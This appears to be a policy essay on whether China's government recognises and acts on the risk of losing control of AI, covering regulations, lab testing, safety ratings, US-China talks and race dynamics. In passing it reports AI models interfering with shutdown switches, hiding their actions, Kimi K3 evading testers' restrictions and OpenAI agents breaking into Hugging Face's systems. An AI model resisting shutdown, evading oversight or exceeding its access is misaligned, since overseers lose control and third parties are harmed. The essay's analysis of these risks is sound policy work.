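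The regulators' experts now understand why AI is difficult to control about as well as anyone who follows the published research. There was some reason to think that officials were repeating the phrase without understanding this. The second framework included a "one-click" switch, which works only if the AI doesn't interfere with it. But a year later the drafters described models that had interfered with such a switch. We can't tell from speeches written by staff whether Xi or his ministers understand the problem, and the same is true of most heads of government.

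The claim that the Chinese government is ignorant of the risks could still be true of their probability and timing. No Chinese leader has put a number on the chance of catastrophe, as Hubinger did, or suggested that it could come within a decade. The third framework says that recursive self-improvement deserves "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), a phrase officials might also use about a more familiar risk, such as a new strain of flu. The same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). One would expect all of this from leaders who regard the danger as real but distant, but also from leaders who are privately alarmed and don't want to frighten investors or appear to follow an American lead.

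If the first explanation is right, China's leaders are not ignorant of the risks. They would have heard the argument from both Chinese and foreign scientists and found it less urgent than Anthropic's researchers do. Many informed people outside China agree with them, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who said in September 2026 that the warnings were exaggerated.

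## Does China act on the risks it describes?

Chinese regulators act forcefully to stop chatbots from saying forbidden things, but they have adopted almost no binding measures against the risk, which they themselves warn about, that AI might escape human control. Some Chinese laboratories test for that risk, and Moonshot weakened a model's hacking ability before releasing it, though no Chinese rule appears to require either. In September 2026 Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown, then agreed within two weeks to regular talks with Washington about AI risks.

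### Rules with legal force

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) distinguishes China's high-level guidelines from its technical rules, which cover a model's training data, the content it may generate, and the steps a developer must complete before offering it to users. The CAC has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Under interim measures of 2023, a company whose chatbot could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment before opening it to the public.

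The assessment is demanding. In a February 2024 standard, TC260 told developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it must refuse 95 per cent of those put to it. The list of risks begins with inciting people to subvert the state and also covers discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, but it doesn't include loss of control. In an October 2023 draft, the committee did advise developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for any of these.

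The 2023 measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore let a model rewrite its own training code for months without filing anything under the measures. If AI made the sudden leap in intelligence that TC260 described in 2025, it might well do so during such internal work, before any customer had used it.

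Other binding rules have a similar focus. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Labels help against the faked videos that Chen Yixin put near the top of his list, but would do nothing about a model that resisted being switched off. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. It has the highest legal rank of these texts but doesn't specify what developers should measure.

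Ethics review comes closest to regulating research itself. Trial rules issued in 2023 by the science ministry and other departments require outside experts to review certain projects a second time, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. A reviewer worried about a self-improving agent might be able to use that clause. But the rules cover all of science, from embryo research to brain implants, and set no threshold for dangerous abilities in AI.

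### Guidelines on agents

The CAC and other departments issued guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms.

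These guidelines are more practical than anything in the earlier documents. A developer that can detect and stop an office agent as it deletes the wrong files has part of what it would need to stop a more dangerous one. However, the guidelines assume that the agent doesn't hide what it is doing, and some of the models described in TC260's third framework did. The Straits Times writes that the guidelines "require" these improvements, but guidelines rank below the binding measures on chatbots.

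| Text | Force | Applies to | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register, 2022 | Binding | Public services | Very little |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Public services | Very little; the tests cover content |
| Ethics review rules, 2023 | Binding, on trial | Research projects | Some, for highly autonomous systems |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | AI-generated content | None |
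| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2026 | Binding, in general terms | Mostly government policy | Indirect |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance | Developers and users of agents | Direct, for everyday failures |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | The whole industry | Direct |

The pattern in the table may not last. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese regulation as a series of small steps, whose focus shifted in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The agent guidelines could be an early version of a binding rule, but nobody outside the ministries knows whether such a law would cover research inside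 a laboratory.

### Why content comes first

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP 2026), from an American think tank that wants the United States to win the technology competition, attributes this pattern to how Beijing divides the work among its agencies. It describes the American debate as safety against speed and the Chinese debate as control against speed. The security ministry and the CAC worry that AI will weaken the Party's command over information, while the industry ministry and the state planning commission want factories and offices to adopt AI quickly. Scientists who worry about catastrophic risk have allies in the science ministry and at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but much less power than either group.

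The two groups overlap, as SCSP concedes. The industry ministry helped write the labelling rules, and the CAC supervises TC260, which wrote the most candid official descriptions of loss of control. A regulator that cared only about censorship would have had no need to publish them. Still, the account fits what regulators enforce. Even a think tank under the industry ministry included "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims, in the safety benchmark that Wong and Fedasiuk describe.

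It also fits the penalties companies face. A Chinese developer whose chatbot insults the Party could lose its business within days, but one that skips testing whether its model can copy itself faces no known penalty. A safety team with limited time will work on preventing the insults, whatever its members privately believe about the risk of self-copying.

### What the laboratories do

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu and several other signatories, including the French company Mistral, missed that deadline.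 Signing shows that Zhipu was willing to accept the principle in front of foreigners, but not that it had decided what level of risk would make it stop.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made a domestic pledge through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and be more open about them. Unlike the promise made in Seoul, the pledge does not commit companies to giving up a model that is too dangerous, so a company could fulfill it and still release such a model.

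An unnamed source told the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks, which are severe dangers from the most capable systems, but doesn't publish the results. If this is true, DeepSeek takes these risks seriously enough to use scarce computing power to test for them, though outsiders can't tell how hard the tests are or whether a bad result has ever delayed a model.

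Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has been far more open. Its framework sets a "yellow line" and a "red line" for each danger. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. A model that crosses a red line should not go any further, which can mean suspending development as well as release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-copying and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed the one for biology and chemistry.

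This is serious work on the dangers that TC260 describes, and the state partly funded it. But the laboratory can't stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from releasing anything. The tests also date from July 2025, and models have become much more capable since then, so the absence of red-line results is weak evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

Moonshot is the best example of a company giving something up. The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026) that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81. The previous model had scored 33, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It then published the weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power and the right data train the skills back in. Moonshot also had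 a recent reason to look careful, because British testers had caught Kimi K3 evading their restrictions that August.

Even so, the removal put Moonshot at a disadvantage. It competes on benchmark scores, and some customers want a model that can attack their own systems to find weak points. A company that thought Americans had made up the danger could have kept the extra 9.5 points.

### How outsiders rate them

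The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight companies in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from published sources and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling superhuman AI. Eight outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area.

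Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control superhuman AI. Zhipu and DeepSeek had both failed in the July 2025 edition.

The grades partly measure openness. A company that tests its models in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does, gets less credit than one that publishes the same tests. The institute acknowledged in the July edition that Chinese companies have less of a tradition of publishing this kind of information, and that they rely less on their own safety policies because the state already regulates them. The second reason holds for content but not for loss of control, which little binding regulation covers.

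The gap between the best American companies and the Chinese ones is therefore probably real but smaller than it looks. Meta and xAI did no better than Zhipu or DeepSeek, so nationality explains only part of the difference. The ratings are a year old and don't include Moonshot, which has since become the leading Chinese developer on some tests.

### "Fear-mongering"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for a slowdown the same weekend. Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of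 AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

Guo criticized foreigners for talking about the dangers of AI on the same day that another part of the government, TC260, published its warning about signs of recursive self-improvement. But it isn't clear that he meant danger from the machines themselves. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he was answering a question about an essay in which Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The words "confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit a complaint about export controls better than a prediction about rogue software.

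Amodei's terms would have been hard for any Chinese government to accept. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" and continue the controls on advanced chips, so China would have had to slow down and stay behind. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and thinks Beijing is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown that Washington imposed on China alone.

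Gabriel Wagner, a researcher whom The News International also quotes, finds more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, since both warn about agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. They disagree most about who should hold back. Beijing hasn't said whether it would accept a slowdown that applied equally to China and the US, and Washington hasn't offered one.

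### Two accounts of the same talks

The two governments had talked about AI before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and a statement by Joe Biden and Xi in Lima later that year that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the change of American president. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington had treated it as a specialised channel for managing risks, whereas Beijing seems to have regarded it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as the climate talks once did.

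*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September 2026. China and the United States had held it during the eighth round of their trade and economic consultations. By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, which was under way at the time, the two governments had agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

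*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements of the dialogue, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

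"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the American name for the dialogue does not prove that Beijing is now negotiating about machines far beyond human ability. The dialogue could cover chatbots for children as easily as an intelligence explosion.

The accounts differ much more about November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
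|---|---|---|
| Safety in general | Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI | Xi calls on both sides to guard against safety risks and keep AI "under human control" |
| Military use | Both leaders agreed that a person must be involved in any major military action | No mention in the summary of the meeting |
| Testing before release | The two sides expect to exchange methods | No mention in the summary of the meeting |
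| Incident channel | Agreed, for prompt warnings of serious incidents | Agreed in September; no mention in November |

The claim about military decisions comes from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who called it one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese summary has one sentence on AI, which it presents as a remark by Xi rather than an agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment, or Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to announce a limit on his own army. Neither side has explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

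There is even less evidence of a broader agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase doesn't appear in the Chinese summary, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's public opposition to global rules on the same day. It may be a loose description of whatever the leaders said about military use.

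The incident channel is the most useful measure that both governments have confirmed, but they have said little about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, partly because more tightly restricted American models had been less help. Neither government has said whether it would have to tell the other about such a break-in by one of its own country's models.

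Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would matter more than another statement about human control, since both governments could use a shared test to detect when a model had become dangerous. Beijing would give up little by agreeing to the exchange, but it's unclear from its official summary whether it has.

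### The army

China's public military doctrine contains few signs of restraint. For more than a decade, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has discussed "intelligentization" (智能化), which means building AI into weapons, planning and command. SCSP notes that the 2019 defence white paper made this a formal objective. In 2022 Xi told the Party congress to speed up development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

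Chinese diplomats sound more cautious. Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, urged governments in September 2026 to approach military AI carefully, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But the limits China has proposed are narrow. In a 2018 position paper on autonomous weapons, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not fit that description. China also declined to endorse the plan for responsible military AI that the United States and about 60 other countries supported in Seoul in 2024.

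Some Chinese military writers worry about the technology. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts who doubted that AI systems were reliable enough for war and feared that they could cause escalation. Their worries resemble those of American officers. The Party also has a political reason to hesitate, because it insists on absolute command of the army and would not want to give up any of that control to AI. But commanders who distrust their subordinates may find a machine that follows orders attractive.

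Military doctrine is weak evidence of whether China acts on the risk of losing control of AI, because the army's published plans concern drones, sensors and faster decisions, most of which need no general intelligence. The plans do slightly weaken the claim Bessent made in an American television interview, since a real commitment to keep a person in every major decision should eventually appear in Chinese military writing.

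### Would a sincere government slow down?

Beijing could mean its warnings that AI might threaten human survival and still keep building it, because whether slowing down would make China safer depends on what the United States does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that China has a 10 per cent chance of building the first dangerously powerful system, and the United States 90 per cent. Whoever gets there has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. The total risk is then 20 per cent. If China spends extra time on safety, it might halve its own risk but also halve its chance of being first, and the total becomes

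(0.05 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.20) = 0.195.

If the United States does the same, it halves its own risk, and China's chance of being first might double to 20 per cent. The total becomes

(0.20 × 0.20) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12.

The American slowdown reduces the risk by eight percentage points, compared with half a point for the Chinese one. A country that is behind therefore has much less reason to slow down by itself, even if its leaders are just as frightened. It has no lead to use for safety work, whereas the country ahead can use part of its lead this way and probably still arrive first.

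This reply is only a partial defense. It considers only the first dangerous system, but a model several months behind the frontier can still help criminals attack a power station, and nobody can recall its weights once they are public. China also influences the leader, because American companies cite Chinese competition as a reason not to stop. And a laggard that was afraid should want the leader to slow down. In September, three of the leading American developers asked for a slowdown, and Beijing could have answered with terms of its own. Its failure to do so is better evidence of a lack of alarm than its failure to slow down unilaterally, though the demand for chip controls gave it an easy reason to refuse.

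By the same test, much of the American industry is insincere. Amodei thinks AI agents could take over the internet within a year, and Anthropic continues to build them. He would answer that a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it, and that stopping alone would let others take the lead. Chinese officials could make a similar argument, although China has less of a lead to protect.

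Trump does not share Beijing's stated concern about AI, so his refusal to slow down is consistent with what he says. He called fears of extinction a "hoax", and told reporters in September that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. But his Treasury secretary, Bessent, talks about shared risks and keeping human judgment in command while insisting that American laboratories maintain their lead. If continuing to build AI proved that Beijing's warnings were insincere, it would prove the same of Bessent's.

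Refusing to slow down is therefore weak evidence about either country's sincerity. Measures that slow development less are a better test, because a government that feared these risks would take them whether it was ahead or behind. It could require laboratories to test their strongest models, including those used only internally, for self-copying and deception, and to report dangerous results. It could also rehearse its response to a model escaping. Su thinks China's central control over infrastructure may help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could, but Wang cautions that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control.

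Beijing could take such measures more easily than most governments. The CAC can already keep a chatbot from the public until it has answered a thousand questions acceptably, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has written tests for more serious dangers. By early December 2026, regulators had not made tests of this more serious kind compulsory. Requiring them would slow China down very little, so the omission suggests that its leaders regard loss of control as a real danger but not a pressing one.

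## How quickly could China's position change, and what would follow?

If Xi Jinping became convinced that AGI was near and decisive, Beijing could probably change its official line within months. It could probably also pool much of China's existing computing power within a year or so, though getting many more chips would take longer. Even a sincere statement from an official today that China isn't racing is therefore a poor guide to what China will be doing in two years.

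### The danger of converting late

Dean Ball was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI to work on policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In December 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was thankful China didn't seem convinced of AGI's importance. He worried that it might become convinced late, when it was already far behind, because latecomers have to do more to catch up. He thought dangerous outcomes were "very possible" in that case.

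Ball didn't spell out the extra harm a late start could cause. A country that starts early can catch up by spending steadily, but one that thinks it is a year behind, with two years left, has more reason to gamble. It might skip safety tests, steal a rival's model, sabotage data centres or threaten Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

Those gambles make sense only to a government with fairly specific beliefs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists three that spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release: AGI is imminent, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever gets it first will dominate for good. A government that rejects any one of them can wait. If AGI arrives gradually, for instance, a follower can copy each step. Even Chinese AI companies may not hold all three, since jacquesthibs has the impression that they expect AGI but not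 superintelligence.

Being behind doesn't always cause panic. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a visitor to Beijing in 2024 who found "quiet confidence" among investors and technologists that China would get its AI training done whatever the United States did. People who expect to catch up anyway have little reason to gamble. But Liang Wenfeng sounded much less relaxed about chips in 2026.

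The best-known forecast of a sudden push is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China's leader, who has long preferred factories to software, gives in to Party hawks in mid-2026 and commits fully to AI. The state begins to bring the best researchers into one group, builds it a giant data centre at a nuclear power station and sends it more than 80 per cent of new chips. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the leading American model. Mid-2026 has passed, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are still separate companies competing for scarce chips. The forecast was wrong about the date, but the same events could still happen later.

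Beijing has a way to organise such a push. The Jamestown Foundation describes a "new national system" (新型举国体制) in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. Jamestown thinks this system already supports the pursuit of AGI. Even if that is wrong, Beijing could redirect the system towards AGI.

Pooling chips could matter a lot. Suppose one American laboratory controls a quarter of America's 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Beijing gives a single Chinese laboratory half of China's 10 per cent. The American laboratory then has 3.6 times as much compute, instead of the 20 times that Liang complained about. If the Chinese laboratory's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods triple its effect, the lag falls from about 18 months to

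ln 3.6 / ln(2.5 × 3) = 0.64 years,

or about eight months. The real gain would be smaller, because the chips are of different makes, sit in many places and already have users. Washington could also pool its own. But one contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* makes a similar point, that the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can do a lot to coordinate computing centres.

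If Beijing decided to race, Qian doesn't expect it to rush towards the purely software-based AGI that American laboratories have in mind. But a leader in a hurry would probably consult Liang, who, like those laboratories, puts software before robots.

### How Chinese policy turns

Chinese policy on a technology usually changes in stages. Experts brief officials, and if the general secretary considers the subject a priority, the Politburo may hold one of its study sessions, which ChinaTalk describes as regular two-hour meetings on a single topic. A central document follows, and ministries and provinces then receive money and targets. Five-Year Plans are especially important at that point because they shape budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives, as AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains.

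A briefing doesn't guarantee that any of this will follow. Gao Wen, a computer scientist, led the Politburo's first study session on AI in 2018 and also wrote about catastrophic risks. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it was unclear at first whether such concerns were reaching government deliberations.

One recent change is that Chinese officials have become more worried about AI's effect on jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that he asked roughly a dozen Chinese policy experts to rank seven risks from AI. They ranked its effect on employment sixth in early 2024 and second two years later, almost level with misinformation. He warns that these surveys are very unscientific, but policy moved in the same direction.

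Several policy insiders told Sheehan that a dispute in Wuhan had started the shift. In June 2024 a taxi company there complained publicly that robotaxis were taking drivers' livelihoods, and the argument spread online after a robotaxi hit a jaywalker, who wasn't seriously hurt. Fourteen months later, the AI+ opinions called for assessments of the risk to employment. A national standard then explained how to conduct them, and the Five-Year Plan addressed the subject in March 2026. But the assessments weren't compulsory, and when Sheehan wrote that spring, the labour ministry hadn't produced the policy it had promised in January.

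Beijing moved much faster after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Politburo promoted *tongyong rengong zhineng* within five months. According to Sheehan, the leadership's priority shifted from control to catching up, and the CAC greatly weakened its rules on generative AI. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that Beijing reacts faster to a rival's lead than to a social risk. If so, it might take less time to start racing than to start regulating.

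China's language on the risk of losing control has also changed quickly. In late 2025, AI Safety in China found that experts, not top leaders, were driving discussion of frontier risks at the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event. By July 2026, Xi himself was talking about loss of control.

### How China came to take climate change seriously

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) gives a longer example. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity in China often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent, and officials worried more about blackouts than warming. China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 but resisted binding limits on its emissions. Some Chinese commentators called the subject a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋) to slow China's development.

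Meanwhile, the state was paying for climate science. *Shaping China's Climate Community* (2023) describes how Ding Yihui helped the National Climate Center build a network of 700 scientists after becoming its first director in 1994. Twelve government agencies later spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and their 2006 report found that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 a Five-Year Plan made clean technology a core aim, and public denial of climate change stopped, perhaps partly because of censorship. The University of Bath's *Professor Yixian Sun on his new database tracking Chinese climate ‘leadership’* reports that the number of global climate initiatives launched or run by China has grown since 2009, which gives some independent support for the timing.

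Chan argues that the conviction is genuine because worries about energy security alone wouldn't explain why China is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. But in DigiChina's forum, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University calls the 15th Five-Year Plan "disappointing" and "conservative" on climate, though he adds that China tends to deliver more clean energy than it promises.

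Climate policy resembles AI most closely in the diplomacy. In 2007 President Hu Jintao said that rich countries should cut emissions first, and that economic development was the top priority (第一要务) for developing ones. TC260 used the same four characters about innovation in its 2026 safety framework. Hu spoke after the national assessment had come out, which shows that Beijing could resist foreign demands in public even when its own experts had described the danger. For the same reason, the foreign ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering" in September 2026 is weak evidence that Beijing doubts the risks of AI. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, likewise thinks that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards.

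The comparison works less well in other respects. The agencies could point to worsening droughts in China, whereas nobody can measure the damage from a loss of control over AI that hasn't happened. Clean technology also gave China new exports and reduced its need for imported fuel, but requiring laboratories to test for self-copying would bring no such reward. Roughly nine years passed between the start of the national assessment and the Five-Year Plan of 2011, which would be a very long time in AI.

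Chan also says that China doesn't need to believe in imminent AGI to take large-scale AI risks more seriously. That is true of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but less true of an intelligence explosion. Officials who think superintelligence is decades away have little reason to prepare for an intelligence explosion now. If they came to think superintelligence was close, they might well want both to regulate it and to build it first, as many people in Washington do.

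### What might change Beijing's mind?

A visible American breakthrough is the event most likely to start a race. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China has a strategic interest in watching American progress closely, since a small lead could widen fast once one side automated AI research. But Beijing may not recognise the same breakthroughs that Americans do, because, Matt Sheehan told Thompson, China's leaders don't assume that new evidence points to AGI. They would probably be more impressed by a model that disabled a power grid than by one that produced a mathematical proof.

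A serious accident would be more likely to make Beijing cautious, especially if it happened in China. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Qiushi's website published a commentary by 钟言 (Zhong Yan), who wrote that what people had long feared had happened. Zhong explained how a machine with a harmless goal could do great damage, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI gets completely out of control. But Zhong blamed America's market-led policy and called for faster governance, not a halt to development. An accident in a Chinese laboratory would be much harder to blame on Washington. Even a small one might be enough if an incident involving a jaywalker in Wuhan could help change employment policy, though officials might also try to hide it.

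A security shock from foreign models could lead Beijing to take defensive measures or to build similar models itself. Its response has so far been mostly defensive. In July 2026, for example, regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's best models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But an official who fears Anthropic's Mythos may also conclude that China needs its own version. DeepSeek seems to have reached that conclusion when it sought outside money.

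Plentiful Chinese chips would remove a reason for China to wait, though they wouldn't change anyone's beliefs. Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 chips, at the Shanghai AI conference in July. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls this an expensive but viable way to train larger models on weaker chips. It also mentions projections in the US Congress that China could match Nvidia's H200 in 2028, four years after the H200 came out. Foreigners would have more warning of a growing chip supply than of the other changes, because chip factories take years to build.

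### Can America slow down if China won't?

The argument that Thompson often hears has four steps:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't.

China's intentions have no bearing on the first step. They affect the other premises differently under each of the four readings.

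| Reading | Step 2: America can't slow down unless China does | Step 3: China won't slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine disinterest | Weaker, for as long as the disinterest lasts | Mostly beside the point, since Beijing has no race to call off |
| Constrained interest | Weaker, for as long as chips are scarce | Stronger, though a country that is behind would gain from a joint slowdown |
| Concealed pursuit | Stronger | Stronger, and any Chinese promise would be hard to check |
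| Divided system | Somewhat stronger, since companies would keep closing the gap | Weaker, since Beijing could restrain them without giving up a goal of its own |

The second step also assumes that losing the race would be disastrous. The Lowy Institute traces this idea to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as enough technology for complete world domination. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for racing, *Situational Awareness*, asserts that superintelligence would give such an advantage. According to Sheehan, Scott Bessent believes that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities.

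Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but he doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, an idea he said nuclear security specialists find very hard to accept. An attacker would have to disable almost every missile and hidden submarine at once, and be sure it had succeeded. This is a strong objection to the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive. It is weaker if automated research made those months equivalent to decades, as IAPS thinks possible. Without a decisive advantage, coming second would be damaging but survivable, and America could slow down without unacceptable risk under any of the readings.

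Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree that it is a prisoner's dilemma. They call it a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer a joint slowdown but each fears that the other will cheat. Some invented scores show the difference. Say that America gets 10 if both countries slow down, 3 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would score more than 10, so America should race whatever China does. In a trust dilemma it scores less, say 7, because the winner might lose control of what it built. If p is the probability that China slows down too, America should slow down when

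10p > 7p + 3(1 − p),

which means when p is above one half. Anyone who says that America would slow down if only China did is therefore describing a trust dilemma, whether they realise it or not. In that case, better information about China is worth a great deal, because it could move p across the threshold.

America could also slow down somewhat on its own. A six-month delay would leave it ahead if Liang is right that China is 12 to 18 months behind, but not if the gap is three months. A fast follower that trains on American models would also slow down when the Americans did. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that Beijing would hardly be so relaxed about an American lead of a year or two if it believed in superintelligence. That is a good argument for a short slowdown but a weaker one for a long one, which would give Beijing more time to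 change its mind.

American policy can influence whether China's position changes. Graylin warns in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that a strategy built on an incomplete understanding of China could be far worse than the threat it is meant to counter. Ball, who doesn't oppose building AI quickly, thinks Americans shouldn't say that winning the race would secure permanent American hegemony. A Chinese leader who believed that claim would have a much better reason to race than any he has now.
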